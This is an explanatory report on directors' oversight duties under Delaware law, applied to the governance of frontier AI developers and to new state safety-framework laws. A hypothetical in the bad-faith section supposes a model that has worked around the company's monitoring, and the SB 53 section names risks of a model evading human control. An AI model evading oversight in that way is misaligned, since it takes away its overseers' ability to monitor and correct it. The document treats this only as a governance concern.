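# Red flags that should trigger a board inquiry into AI safety

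## The board's duty of oversight and who holds it at AI companies

In American corporate law, a red flag is a warning that a company's board of directors knows about and that is so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. Delaware judges developed the idea in cases about kickbacks to doctors, unreported bank transactions and contaminated ice cream. The law of the state where a company is incorporated governs its directors' duties to it, and a large share of big American companies are incorporated in Delaware, including most of the leading American developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models).

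A company's board oversees its management. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the directors, who choose the chief executive, approve the largest decisions and watch how the company handles its main risks. The chief executive and the other managers run the business from day to day. Some directors are also managers, but most serve part-time alongside other work. For example, Vas Narasimhan, a director of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is also chief executive of the drug company Novartis. A director with a job like that sees the papers that managers prepare for each meeting and whatever else he or she thinks to ask for, but does not read test logs or attend engineers' discussions of whether a model is ready.

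The law is therefore concerned with how information reaches the board. A guide for directors, written by lawyers and published on Mondaq, advises boards to make one senior officer, usually the chief compliance officer or the general counsel, responsible for regular risk reports, and to give that officer direct access to the board between meetings. It also advises boards to require management to pass on whistleblower complaints and regulators' inquiries promptly. Without that requirement, managers may get to decide whether the board hears about their own mistakes.

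### Caremark, Stone and the ice cream case

Directors must try in good faith to make sure they have a system for learning whether the company is obeying the law. Lawyers still call this the Caremark duty, or the oversight duty, after a case involving Caremark International. The health-care company had paid doctors who sent it patients, and the federal case that followed cost it about $250 million. Shareholders then brought a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, against its directors. William Allen, who headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, described the duty in a 1996 opinion approving a settlement under which the directors paid nothing.

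The Delaware Supreme Court adopted the duty ten years later, in Stone v. Ritter. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million after its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The court upheld the dismissal of the shareholders' suit because the bank had a reporting system and the plaintiffs could not identify a warning that its directors had ignored. The court also held that oversight is part of the duty of loyalty, and that holding has mattered more than the dismissal.

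For years, suits over board oversight nearly always failed. The legal scholar Shapira (2025) writes in *Conceptualizing Caremark* that specialists regarded the doctrine as toothless, because plaintiffs had to meet a high standard of evidence before they could see much of what the directors had done.

Marchand v. Barnhill did a good deal to change that in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company, made little besides ice cream. In 2015 a listeria outbreak from its products killed three people, and the company recalled everything it sold, stopped production and laid off more than a third of its workers. Tests had found listeria in its plants during the previous two years, and managers had the results, but the minutes of the board's meetings showed no discussion of them. The board had no food-safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report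 bad news to it. The directors answered that Blue Bell followed government food-safety rules and that inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court said this showed only that managers were dealing with regulators. It let the suit go ahead, reasoning that a company that depends on selling safe food needs a board that makes its own effort to oversee food safety.

Courts now call a risk of this kind "mission critical". *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, an essay from Harvard's Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics, says courts have given no clear test for the term but finds some patterns in the cases. A risk qualifies most easily when the company has a single line of business and breaking the law could stop it from operating. In a company with several lines, a risk in one key operation can also qualify. The essay lists companies whose core business is AI among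 those where a suit over AI might succeed. AI is about as central to Anthropic and OpenAI as food was to Blue Bell. Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, so a plaintiff would find it harder to show that an AI risk there is mission critical.

### Having no system, and ignoring what it shows

Directors can breach the oversight duty by never trying to set up a reporting system. They can also breach it by having a system and consciously failing to act on what it shows. Shapira calls suits of the first kind information-systems claims and suits of the second kind red-flags claims. (He adds a third claim, against directors who approve a plan to profit by breaking the law, though technically that is not a failure of oversight.)

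Blue Bell was an information-systems case. Managers did not pass the listeria results on to the directors, so the directors had no warnings to ignore. If red-flags claims were the only kind, a board could protect itself by staying ignorant. Shapira sees combating such willful blindness as the main purpose of information-systems claims.

A board deciding whether to open an inquiry has already received a warning, so its legal exposure lies in red-flags claims. In these cases, courts examine how clear the warning was and how directly it was tied to the harm the company later suffered, which judges call the corporate trauma. Directors constantly receive reports of risks that are general, emerging or already being managed. Lawyers call these yellow flags, and the law does not expect directors to act on each one. Delaware judges have had to decide how to distinguish yellow flags from red ones in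 several cases, including a 2026 decision about Boeing. A careful board will still investigate many yellow flags, because the harm may be close by the time a warning legally counts as a red flag.

### Bad faith and carelessness

In both kinds of claim the plaintiff must prove bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were failing to do their duty. Even gross carelessness is not enough. Suppose a board receives a report that a model has worked around the company's monitoring. If the directors discuss it for half an hour and accept a fix that any expert would have called weak, they may well have been negligent, but that alone does not prove bad faith. They would be acting in bad faith if they understood the report to mean that the company was breaking a safety law and agreed to ask nothing more because the answer might delay a launch.

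Directors seldom write such reasoning down, so judges infer it from external signs. Shapira collects several from the cases, including how central the risk was to the company, how past warnings relate to the present problem, and how clear the breached legal obligation was.

Whether directors are personally liable for damages can depend on whether they were careless or knowingly failed in their oversight. Delaware directors owe their company a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. In 1985, in Smith v. Van Gorkom, the Delaware Supreme Court found directors liable for approving a sale of their company too hastily. The state's legislature responded by letting companies add a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care, and most large companies now have one. The clause cannot cover disloyalty or acts that are not in good faith. Because Stone v. Ritter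 treated conscious failures of oversight as breaches of loyalty, the clause usually protects a director who was merely careless but not one who knowingly ignored a problem. In 2023, in a case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that corporate officers also owe a duty of oversight.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. Directors of these for-profit companies must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's charter names responsibly developing and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Its directors therefore have express legal room to hold back a profitable model for the public's sake. However, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that while this corporate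 form lets directors weigh public interests, it does not make them directly accountable to anyone besides the shareholders.

Being a public benefit corporation does not change the board's duty of oversight. It may still help a plaintiff, because a company whose charter names responsible AI development as its purpose can hardly argue that safety is a side issue. Caremark, Stone and Marchand concerned ordinary corporations, so they don't settle how much weight a court would give that argument.

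### Anthropic

Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026, the day after Anthropic (2026) announced their price. Its shareholders, who could bring a derivative suit, now include members of the public, who have little say over who sits on the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for that sale of shares, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of the directors and is run by people with no financial stake in the company. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that this majority is four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing to mean that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The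 trustees are not directors, but they choose most of the people who owe the oversight duty.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, largely determines what those people hear about safety. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Under the version in force since July 2026, staff write a Risk Report on the company's models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and decide what it means for development and release. They then send the report, their decisions and the internal feedback to the board and the trust. So managers have normally judged a risk acceptable before the board sees the report. However, the board and the trust must both approve the report when a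 decision relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risks that other developers already create.

The board gets a quarterly update on all staff reports that the company may be breaking its own policy, whether or not they prove true. It also gets prompt notice of any report that the company substantiates and that involves a material safety risk. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must be among those who receive it. In April 2026, according to its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) also gave the trustees regular briefings and the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report. Under the policy's governance rules, information for the board goes to the board as a whole, and no committee is named to receive it. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas specialist in AI law, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit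 mandate for managers to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI divides oversight between two boards. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a Delaware public benefit corporation has run the business, and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, has controlled that company. The Foundation owns 26% of the equity and appoints and can remove all of the company's directors. Many directors sit on both boards.

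The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. Stokel-Walker reports that, under an agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can order changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Its chair, Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's. He can attend every meeting of the company's board as an observer and see the information it receives about AI safety decisions, according to an Associated Press interview in SecurityWeek's *Who is Zico Kolter?*. Paul Christiano, who joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, is also a non-voting observer at the company. Within the company, a Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates decides whether to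 release it.

A warning can therefore reach one board but not the other. If the committee learns in a closed session that a model behaved dangerously in testing, the company's board, as a body, finds out only if managers report it separately or someone who sits on both boards raises it. The committee's proceedings are confidential, which Kolter cited when he declined to say whether the committee had ever stopped a release. If a regulator sends a letter about a product to the company's board, Kolter and Christiano can hear of it as observers, but a Foundation director with no seat at the company may not.

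The gap matters in law because the two sets of directors owe their duties to different organisations. The company's directors owe the oversight duty to the company, and its shareholders can sue them on its behalf. The Foundation has no shareholders, so the attorneys general are mainly responsible for policing its directors. A shareholder suing over an ignored warning would have to show that the company's own directors knew of it. Kolter, who may know more about the models' dangers than anyone else on either board, is not one of them. The overlap in membership would make knowledge easier to prove, since the shared directors would also know what they heard at Foundation meetings. But Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, doubts that directors with seats on both boards can avoid being "dazzled by the potential for profits".

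### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, is an ordinary corporation with no public benefit in its charter, and so is Meta. Both gave Delaware as their state of incorporation in their annual reports for 2024. If a company reincorporates in another state, that state's law governs its directors. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI developer xAI, moved from Delaware to Texas in February 2024, so a Texas judge may find Caremark persuasive but does not have to follow it. SpaceX has also sold shares to the public, in the largest such offering until Anthropic's (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). At all three companies AI is one business among several, and a warning from the laboratory has to pass through the parent company's management before any director sees it.

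AI companies' safety frameworks do little to show where a warning would go. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, first published in December 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It found oversight by a board-level risk committee at only three developers: OpenAI, the South Korean company Naver, and Anthropic. OpenAI and Naver each scored 90% on that criterion, but counting Anthropic is generous. It scored 25%, because its board approves the policy and receives reports but has no designated risk committee. The other nine, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, scored 10% or less. Google DeepMind's framework refers to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. On whether risk reports reach senior managers and the board in a structured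 way, OpenAI and Anthropic scored 75%, and xAI, which wrote its framework before SpaceX owned it, scored zero.

These scores rate documents, and Stelling and colleagues caution that a company with few public commitments may have stronger governance internally. Alphabet's directors may hear a great deal about DeepMind's models through channels that its framework doesn't mention. But if they heard nothing, a shareholder could not point to a published rule that required anyone to tell them.

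## When a warning counts as a red flag in law

Two recent decisions of Delaware's Court of Chancery do much to define a red flag. In September 2025 the court let a suit proceed against directors of Regions, an Alabama bank, largely because of one complaint from a lawyer the bank had fired. In August 2026 it dismissed a suit against Boeing's directors, who had received reports of manufacturing problems for three years before a panel blew off one of the company's aircraft.

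Both rulings came before any trial, on motions to dismiss. A derivative claim belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to bring it. A shareholder can sue without asking the board only by showing that at least half of the directors could not judge the claim impartially, for instance because they face a substantial likelihood of liability themselves. At this stage the judge treats the shareholder's specific allegations as true and draws reasonable inferences from them in the shareholder's favour. Many of the allegations come from board minutes and presentations, since Delaware law lets shareholders request certain company records before they sue. The shareholder in the Regions case received about 20,000 pages. Each judge decided only whether the allegations and documents could support an inference of bad faith, not whether any director had acted in bad faith.

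### Boeing's door plug

Zurn (2026), in *In re the Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, had to decide whether Boeing's directors had ignored red flags before an accident on January 5, 2024. A door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, flew off a 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet as the aircraft climbed out of Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries, and the aircraft landed safely. Federal investigators found that four bolts were missing. Boeing workers had removed them to open the plug and replace rivets that were defective when the fuselage arrived from its supplier, Spirit AeroSystems. Nobody on the job that day had experience with door plugs. The workers closed the plug without putting the bolts back and did not record their removal, and no inspector checked the work.

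The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month, and after an audit it alleged that the company had broken its rules 97 times. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had also broken a 2021 agreement that had spared it prosecution over two earlier crashes.

Those crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people and led to an earlier oversight suit before the same judge. In that case, she ruled in 2021 that the first crash was a red flag about a safety system known as MCAS and that the board should have heeded it, Carrier Management (2021) reported. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), Boeing's board at the time had no committee responsible for airplane safety and received no regular safety reports.

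The board that faced the second suit had both, partly because of the terms on which Boeing settled the first. Directors discussed airplane safety at every board meeting. A new Aerospace Safety Committee of independent directors with technical or safety experience met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Its members received reports on defects, repairs, safety incidents and concerns employees had raised, and Boeing aimed to tell directors of any significant incident within 24 hours where practicable. The board's Audit Committee received a yearly report on the company's main compliance risks.

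Three public pension funds used this material against the directors. They argued that the board had seen dozens of red flags, and they used 95 pages of their complaint to list reports, presentations and updates that directors had received over three years. They said even this list was incomplete, but Zurn dismissed the whole suit.

### The conditions for a red flag

The judge's reasoning relies on four conditions, most of them from earlier Delaware decisions. The directors must actually have known of the warning. It must have pointed to lawbreaking or to serious harm for the company. The problem it revealed must have resembled the one that later caused the harm. And the need to act must have been so clear that doing nothing implies bad faith. Many of the reports about Boeing met one or two of these conditions, but in her view none met all four.

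Boeing's failure to keep records of removed parts is a good example, because a missing record contributed to the door plug accident. The FAA requires manufacturers to keep such records. In 2022 and 2023, management told directors that the agency had sent the company letters of investigation and notices of formal action. A later plea agreement disclosed that the FAA had acted many times since 2019 over Boeing's policy on removals. But the pension funds did not show that the directors knew what the notices were about, and Zurn would not infer this from hindsight. She also set aside several employees' accounts of retaliation against whistleblowers because the funds did not allege that directors had heard them.

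This part of the ruling leaves directors who learn only that a regulator has sent some notices legally safer than directors who ask what the notices concern. Information-systems claims are supposed to correct this problem, but the pension funds did not bring one against Boeing's directors, and with so much other reporting on record they would have struggled to win it.

Other reports did not count as red flags because they described a different problem. Directors had heard that workers were leaving too much debris inside aircraft, that the company controlled its tools poorly and that unapproved parts had been installed. They had also heard allegations of retaliation against Boeing employees who carry out certification work for the FAA. Any of these could make an aircraft less safe, but the funds did not allege that any of them had contributed to the accident. The 2018 crash matched what followed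 much more closely, because the judge had treated it as a warning about one identifiable system.

The court's treatment of the reports on "stamping" is the hardest part of the decision to accept. A worker stamps a manufacturing record to certify that a required step or inspection is complete, and a false or mistaken stamp can break federal rules. In 2022 and 2023, management's annual compliance report listed stamping under a high-priority risk. By 2023, noncompliance had held steady for about two years, and management conceded in the report that the company's efforts had not yet produced meaningful improvement. But each report also described management's response, which included analysing the causes, introducing mandatory training and simplifying work instructions. Zurn concluded that directors had learned of a continuing risk that managers were working on, and that the reports did not show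 that the board itself needed to step in.

The clarity of a warning depends partly on what comes with it. A bare report that employees are certifying work they haven't done might well call for directors to act. If managers include a diagnosis and a plan, directors can reasonably believe that someone is dealing with the problem. That belief is hard to reconcile with bad faith, even when the plan isn't working.

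### Business risk and legal risk

Much of what Boeing's board had heard concerned business risk, meaning the hazards that come with a company's plans. Directors knew that the company had come out of the pandemic with a new and inexperienced workforce, that Spirit's fuselages often needed repairs, and that aircraft sometimes moved down the assembly line before workers had finished a step. The door plug accident involved both inexperienced workers and a repair to a Spirit fuselage, but Zurn held that such reports were not red flags.

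Delaware judges treat business risks differently from the risk of breaking the law. Business questions seldom have one right answer, and a judge who knows that a decision turned out badly is poorly placed to say whether it was reasonable when the directors made it. By contrast, statutes and regulations set out what the company must do, and directors have no discretion to have the company break the law. An earlier decision that Zurn quoted describes business risks as "shades of gray" and legal compliance risks as "black and white".

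A shortage of experienced workers is a business risk for a factory, but it also becomes a legal problem if it leads workers to skip inspections that federal rules require. Boeing's directors received reports of both business risks and legal problems, and the pension funds argued that the business risks had helped to cause the legal problems. The judge replied that a board does not act in bad faith merely because it knew of a general risk that later materialised.

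The legal weight of a warning at an AI company depends heavily on whether the law already covers the danger. One of the cases that Zurn cited held that, where no statute or regulation applies, deciding how much effort to put into preventing crimes against the company is a judgment about business risk. By that reasoning, directors have wide freedom to decide how heavily to guard a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft, unless some law sets a minimum. Ignoring a report that a security measure falls short of a legal requirement would be much more dangerous for them.

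It is less clear whether a warning counts as a red flag when it points to a disaster but not to a breach of law. The usual wording of the test covers a company that is breaking the law "or otherwise headed for a corporate trauma", which seems to include a lawful catastrophe. Another decision requires the ignored risks to be obvious legal violations. Zurn cited both without choosing between them. She also cited a judge's remark in 2022 that no Delaware case had yet imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, though he could imagine an extreme case that might. It is therefore uncertain whether a director would be liable for ignoring a warning that a model could cause mass casualties if no law forbade its release.

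### Yellow flags and thorough reporting

Zurn sorted the pension funds' 95 pages into yellow flags about general operations, yellow flags that came with management's response, and reports unrelated to the accident. She took the phrase "yellow flags" from a 2016 decision about the bank Capital One, whose shareholders had also treated several years of regular reports to directors as a series of red flags. The judge in that case said the reports were at most flags of caution.

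The judge objected mainly to how the funds' theory would affect other boards, and she adopted a line from Boeing's lawyers: "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is." Delaware law encourages directors to set up a system that brings them bad news, and Boeing's directors had done so. If shareholders could then use each piece of bad news as proof of disloyalty, a board would be safer receiving less of it, and more boards would become like Blue Bell's.

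The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it also protects boards that do little with the reports they receive. A director can read about the same unsolved violation year after year, and as long as managers report some activity each time, the record becomes evidence that the board was attentive. Yim, Cohen and colleagues note in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* that the judge credited the board with close attention to safety even though some of the efforts reported to it had brought no meaningful improvement.

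The directors won on oversight, but a federal court had already refused to dismiss claims that they were responsible for misleading investors about Boeing's safety oversight. Zurn pointed out that those claims depend on whether Boeing described its oversight truthfully, not on whether the directors carried it out in good faith.

### The Regions complaint

McCormick (2025), in *Brewer v. Turner*, dealt with a simpler problem. From August 2018 to July 2021, Regions charged overdraft fees to customers who had enough money in their accounts when the bank approved a purchase. The bank processed transactions in groups by type, so other payments could reach the account before the purchase did. Suppose a customer with $100 bought something for $60 and the bank approved it. If a $70 bill went through before the purchase did, only $30 was left to cover the purchase, and the bank charged a fee.

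The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, found the practice illegal in 2022. It also found that Regions had known the practice was illegal and could have stopped sooner, but kept charging the fees while it looked for revenue to replace them. The bank denied the findings but agreed to pay $191 million, about $141 million to customers and $50 million as a penalty. A shareholder sued to recover the money from the directors.

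The board had encountered the issue long before. In February 2019 directors discussed a Federal Reserve bulletin on unfair overdraft practices, and that October two board committees resolved to change the order in which the bank processed transactions. In November the board's Audit Committee received a draft legal complaint from Jeffrey Lee, until recently the bank's deputy general counsel. Lee wrote that Regions had fired him for objecting to the fees. He explained which law they broke and why, and wrote that he had been urging managers to stop since March. He also alleged that the internal group reviewing the fees had no power to end them, and that the chief executive had approved a plan to keep collecting them.

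Regions settled with Lee within the month and hired the law firm Buckley to review the practice. Buckley sent the Audit Committee a memorandum at the end of December. That same month, the committee's chair told the board that the changes would take another 14 to 18 months. The illegal fees continued for about 20 months after Lee's complaint.

### A disgruntled source and a pile of lesser warnings

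The directors had reasons to doubt Lee. The bank had passed him over for promotion in favour of a woman, and his complaint mixed the overdraft allegations with a claim of sex discrimination against him. Lee himself said the chief executive saw him as someone who created problems. McCormick said these were good points that might win in the end, but that she could not weigh them against the shareholder's allegations on a motion to dismiss.

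She also had reasons to take the complaint seriously. Identifying legal risks had been part of Lee's job, and he had advised on the practice he was writing about. In *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*, Weinstein, Richter and colleagues add that his account was detailed and specific. They say judges in earlier cases had often declined to treat a whistleblower's complaint as a red flag, because an accusation does not show that the company did anything wrong. Lee's grievance gave directors a reason to check his claims, but it had no bearing on whether the fees were legal, which the board could find out without trusting him.

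The shareholder had listed many other warnings, and the judge rejected nearly all of them as red flags in their own right:

- Other banks had paid hundreds of millions of dollars over their overdraft practices, and federal agencies had published guidance. All of this was public, but the shareholder did not show that the board had learned of it.
- Two senators had written to Regions and other banks asking them to stop charging overdraft fees during the pandemic. They did not accuse the bank of breaking the law.
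- The CFPB had penalised another bank, USAA, in January 2019. Regions's directors discussed that order, but it mostly concerned different violations.
- The Federal Reserve's bulletin did cover the fees that Regions was charging. Even so, McCormick found it difficult to call the bulletin a red flag standing alone.

The bulletin mattered more once Lee's complaint arrived. Directors who had already read a regulator's guidance about such fees then heard from a senior lawyer that their own bank was breaking the rules. Public information about other banks' penalties made it even easier to infer that they understood his warning.

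The judge's rulings on individual directors show how much depended on Lee's complaint. She dismissed the claims against two directors who had retired in April 2019, after the board discussed the USAA order and the bulletin but before Lee wrote. A director who left in 2020, after the complaint, remained a defendant.

### Hiring lawyers, then waiting

The directors answered that they had not ignored Lee, since they had hired Buckley to look into what he said. McCormick agreed that taking legal advice is good. But she reasoned that if hiring a lawyer were enough to rule out bad faith, any board could escape the oversight duty by paying for a memorandum. Regions had blacked out most of Buckley's memorandum before giving it to the shareholder, so she could not tell what Buckley had advised, but she could see that the bank kept charging the fees after Buckley had reported.

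The directors also argued that they had merely been slow, and that delay can never amount to bad faith. The judge thought this ignored human nature, because people often delay on purpose to avoid the cost of doing the right thing. The CFPB had found that Regions did this, and Lee had alleged it three years earlier. The judge distinguished the case from one against the directors of McDonald's over sexual harassment at the company. In that case, once directors knew of the problem, management brought in new policies, training and outside advisers and reported on them to a board committee. The court inferred that the company had changed course and dismissed the claim.

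Set side by side, the two cases come out as follows.

| Condition | Boeing | Regions |
|---|---|---|
| Directors knew of the warning | Yes for most reports. No for the subject of the FAA notices. | Yes. The Audit Committee received Lee's complaint, and the judge inferred that the whole board knew of it. |
| It pointed to lawbreaking or serious harm | Many reports concerned business risks. Some concerned breaches of safety rules. | Yes. A lawyer explained why a current practice was illegal. |
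| It resembled the later harm | Debris, tools and unapproved parts had no alleged link to the missing bolts. | Yes. The CFPB penalised the practice that Lee had described. |
| The need to act was clear | No. Managers reported that they were working on the problems. | Yes. The bank was still charging fees that Lee called illegal. |
| The response suggests bad faith | No. The company tried to fix the problems and delayed some production increases. | Plausibly. The bank kept the fees for about 20 months, and the CFPB found that it did so for revenue. |
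| Ruling before trial | The judge dismissed the suit. | The suit went ahead against 13 directors. |

### Choosing to break the law for profit

Both sets of shareholders also brought a Massey claim, the more serious accusation that directors knowingly had the company break the law because doing so was profitable. Such directors are disloyal even if they expect the company to benefit, because Delaware law does not let them pursue its profits by illegal means.

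The name comes from Massey Energy, a coal company whose Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia exploded in April 2010, killing 29 miners. Strine (2011), in *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation*, described managers who, with the board's knowledge, believed they understood mine safety better than the regulators and accepted frequent accusations of violations as normal. In 2005 the chief executive, Don Blankenship, wrote to mine superintendents telling them to ignore any instruction other than to "run coal". Days later he wrote again to deny that he was putting profits ahead of safety. A jury awarded $2 million to a company safety inspector who alleged that Massey had fired him for reporting violations. In 2008 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges over a fire that had killed two miners, and it paid $20 million to settle claims of about 4,500 violations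 of its water-pollution permits.

The 2011 decision was about a merger. Shareholders wanted to stop a rival from buying Massey, partly because the rival would then control their claims against the directors. Strine declined to block the sale but rejected the directors' argument that those claims were too weak to survive a motion to dismiss.

Zurn saw nothing like this in Boeing's record. The pension funds argued that the board had approved production targets that the company could not meet safely or legally. They did not claim that the targets broke any law, and according to their own complaint, managers moved the targets. In April 2022 management expected 737 MAX production to reach 38 a month by the end of the year, but by December it had postponed the date to mid-2023. An ambitious schedule that managers relax when problems appear is a business decision, and the judge presumed that the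 directors had made it in good faith.

The theory fits Regions much better. If the CFPB was right, the bank knowingly kept an illegal source of income until it could find a legal one. McCormick did not rule on the point, because the red-flags claim was enough for the case to proceed. Weinstein and colleagues found the omission puzzling. McCormick later explained that she had preferred efficiency to completeness, and that the Massey claim would need significant analysis if it became decisive.

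The practical difference between the two theories is what the shareholder must show about the directors' part in the lawbreaking. A red-flags claim requires showing that the directors learned the company was breaking the law and consciously let it continue, while a Massey claim requires showing that they chose the illegal course to make money. A board that learns of a violation and then postpones the remedy to protect revenue can therefore expose itself to a Massey claim as well, even if it never votes to break the law.

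### Whether the decisions conflict

The Regions directors immediately asked to appeal before trial, arguing that McCormick had departed from settled law. They said she had required too little of the shareholder and should have presumed that directors who respond to a red flag in any way act in good faith. She rejected both points in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Denying Application to Certify Interlocutory Appeal*, issued in October 2025. She called the case unusual because a regulator had found, after a long investigation, that the company delayed on purpose. She conceded that it is generally difficult to tell good-faith delay from bad-faith delay, and that the Delaware Supreme Court had never expressly confirmed the standard she applied to the shareholder's allegations. In *Turner v. Brewer* (2025), that court refused to hear the early appeal and did not decide who was right.

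All of this happened before the Boeing ruling, and Zurn did not mention the Regions case in her opinion. The facts explain most of the difference. Regions was charging an illegal fee that it could have dropped, and a regulator had concluded that it kept the fee for the money. Boeing's directors could not end stamping errors by ordering workers to stop making them, although they could have slowed the factory until the training took effect. No regulator had found that Boeing left the errors in place to save money. Severity explains little of the difference, because although Yim and colleagues mention that the door plug accident caused only minor injuries, the harm at Regions was purely financial.

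Even so, the judges read their evidence differently. McCormick read a weak warning together with a strong one and let each reinforce the other. Zurn took Boeing's reports topic by topic and found a reason to discount each. Had she read the reports on inexperienced workers, Spirit's defects and the FAA notices together, they would have looked more like a description of the coming accident, though they would still have lacked a clear statement like Lee's that the company was breaking a particular rule. The judges also differed in how much credit they gave an unfinished remedy. Both boards could point to a group of managers working on the problem and to a plan with future dates.

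Commentators disagree about how much the Boeing decision changes. Yim and colleagues say it appears to narrow liability. They accept that the facts differ from those in the Regions case, but they read the judge's tone and analysis as a return to the days when oversight claims almost never survived. They also say her view of what counts as a red flag is narrow. Breckinridge's newsletter on the earlier ruling, *An Expansion of 'Caremark'?* (2025), had raised the possibility that the law was expanding liability. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026), published after the hearing, described the case as an opportunity for the court to expand liability for boards whose companies fail again after promising reform.

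Other law firms read the ruling as consistent with earlier law. Debevoise writes that it reinforces an already high bar, and that a second failure does not lower that bar. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, call the judge's account of bad faith the traditional one. *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference to Directors* (2026), in the newsletter for directors published by their firm, Skadden, adds that the ruling matters more because other states are trying to attract companies from Delaware by promising to treat directors more favorably, and because the judge now sits on the Delaware Supreme Court. Nelles, Traps and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, also describe the limits on liability as settled, though their firm represented Boeing and the directors in the case.

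The firms that see continuity have the better argument about the legal rules themselves, since Zurn took nearly all of them from earlier decisions. The narrowing that Yim and colleagues detect is in how she applied those rules, above all in her willingness to treat a known and persistent breach of safety rules as a risk being managed. It is unsettled whether other judges will be as generous. By October 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court had ruled on the oversight duty only once since the Blue Bell case, and it has not yet said how long directors may let a known violation continue while managers work on it.

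## Missed commitments in a company's own safety framework

Until 2026, an AI developer that ignored its own safety framework usually broke no law. That changed in California on January 1, 2026, when the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. If directors of a large developer now hear that a model was released without a promised safeguard, the company may have broken the law.

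### How a published policy became a legal duty

SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, puts its main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, protects model weights, uses outside assessors and handles the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

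The duty covers only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

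When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and the other steps it took to follow its framework. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

Under SB 53, a company violates the law if it fails to follow its own framework, just as it does if it fails to publish a required document or makes a misleading statement. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. The law excuses misleading statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. A company that honestly misread its own policy could therefore owe a penalty even if its directors had not acted in bad faith.

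The New York and Illinois laws copy most of this.

| Law | Developers must follow their framework from | Maximum penalty | Annual outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 1, 2028 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Yes, from 2028 |

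New York's version, the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires companies to describe their approach "in detail", a phrase California's law lacks. Its penalties were originally ten times higher, at $10 million and $30 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that legislators cut them to bring them closer to California's.

The audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* may matter more to directors than its fines. The auditor must see unredacted documents, describe every material deviation from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives board-level oversight of catastrophic risk as one example of such a control. After the audit, the company has 30 days to publish a summary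 and a redacted copy of the report. Directors who had read an audit report describing a violation could hardly deny knowing about it. Such a report would resemble the complaint that Regions received from its former lawyer, except that its author would have no grievance against the company.

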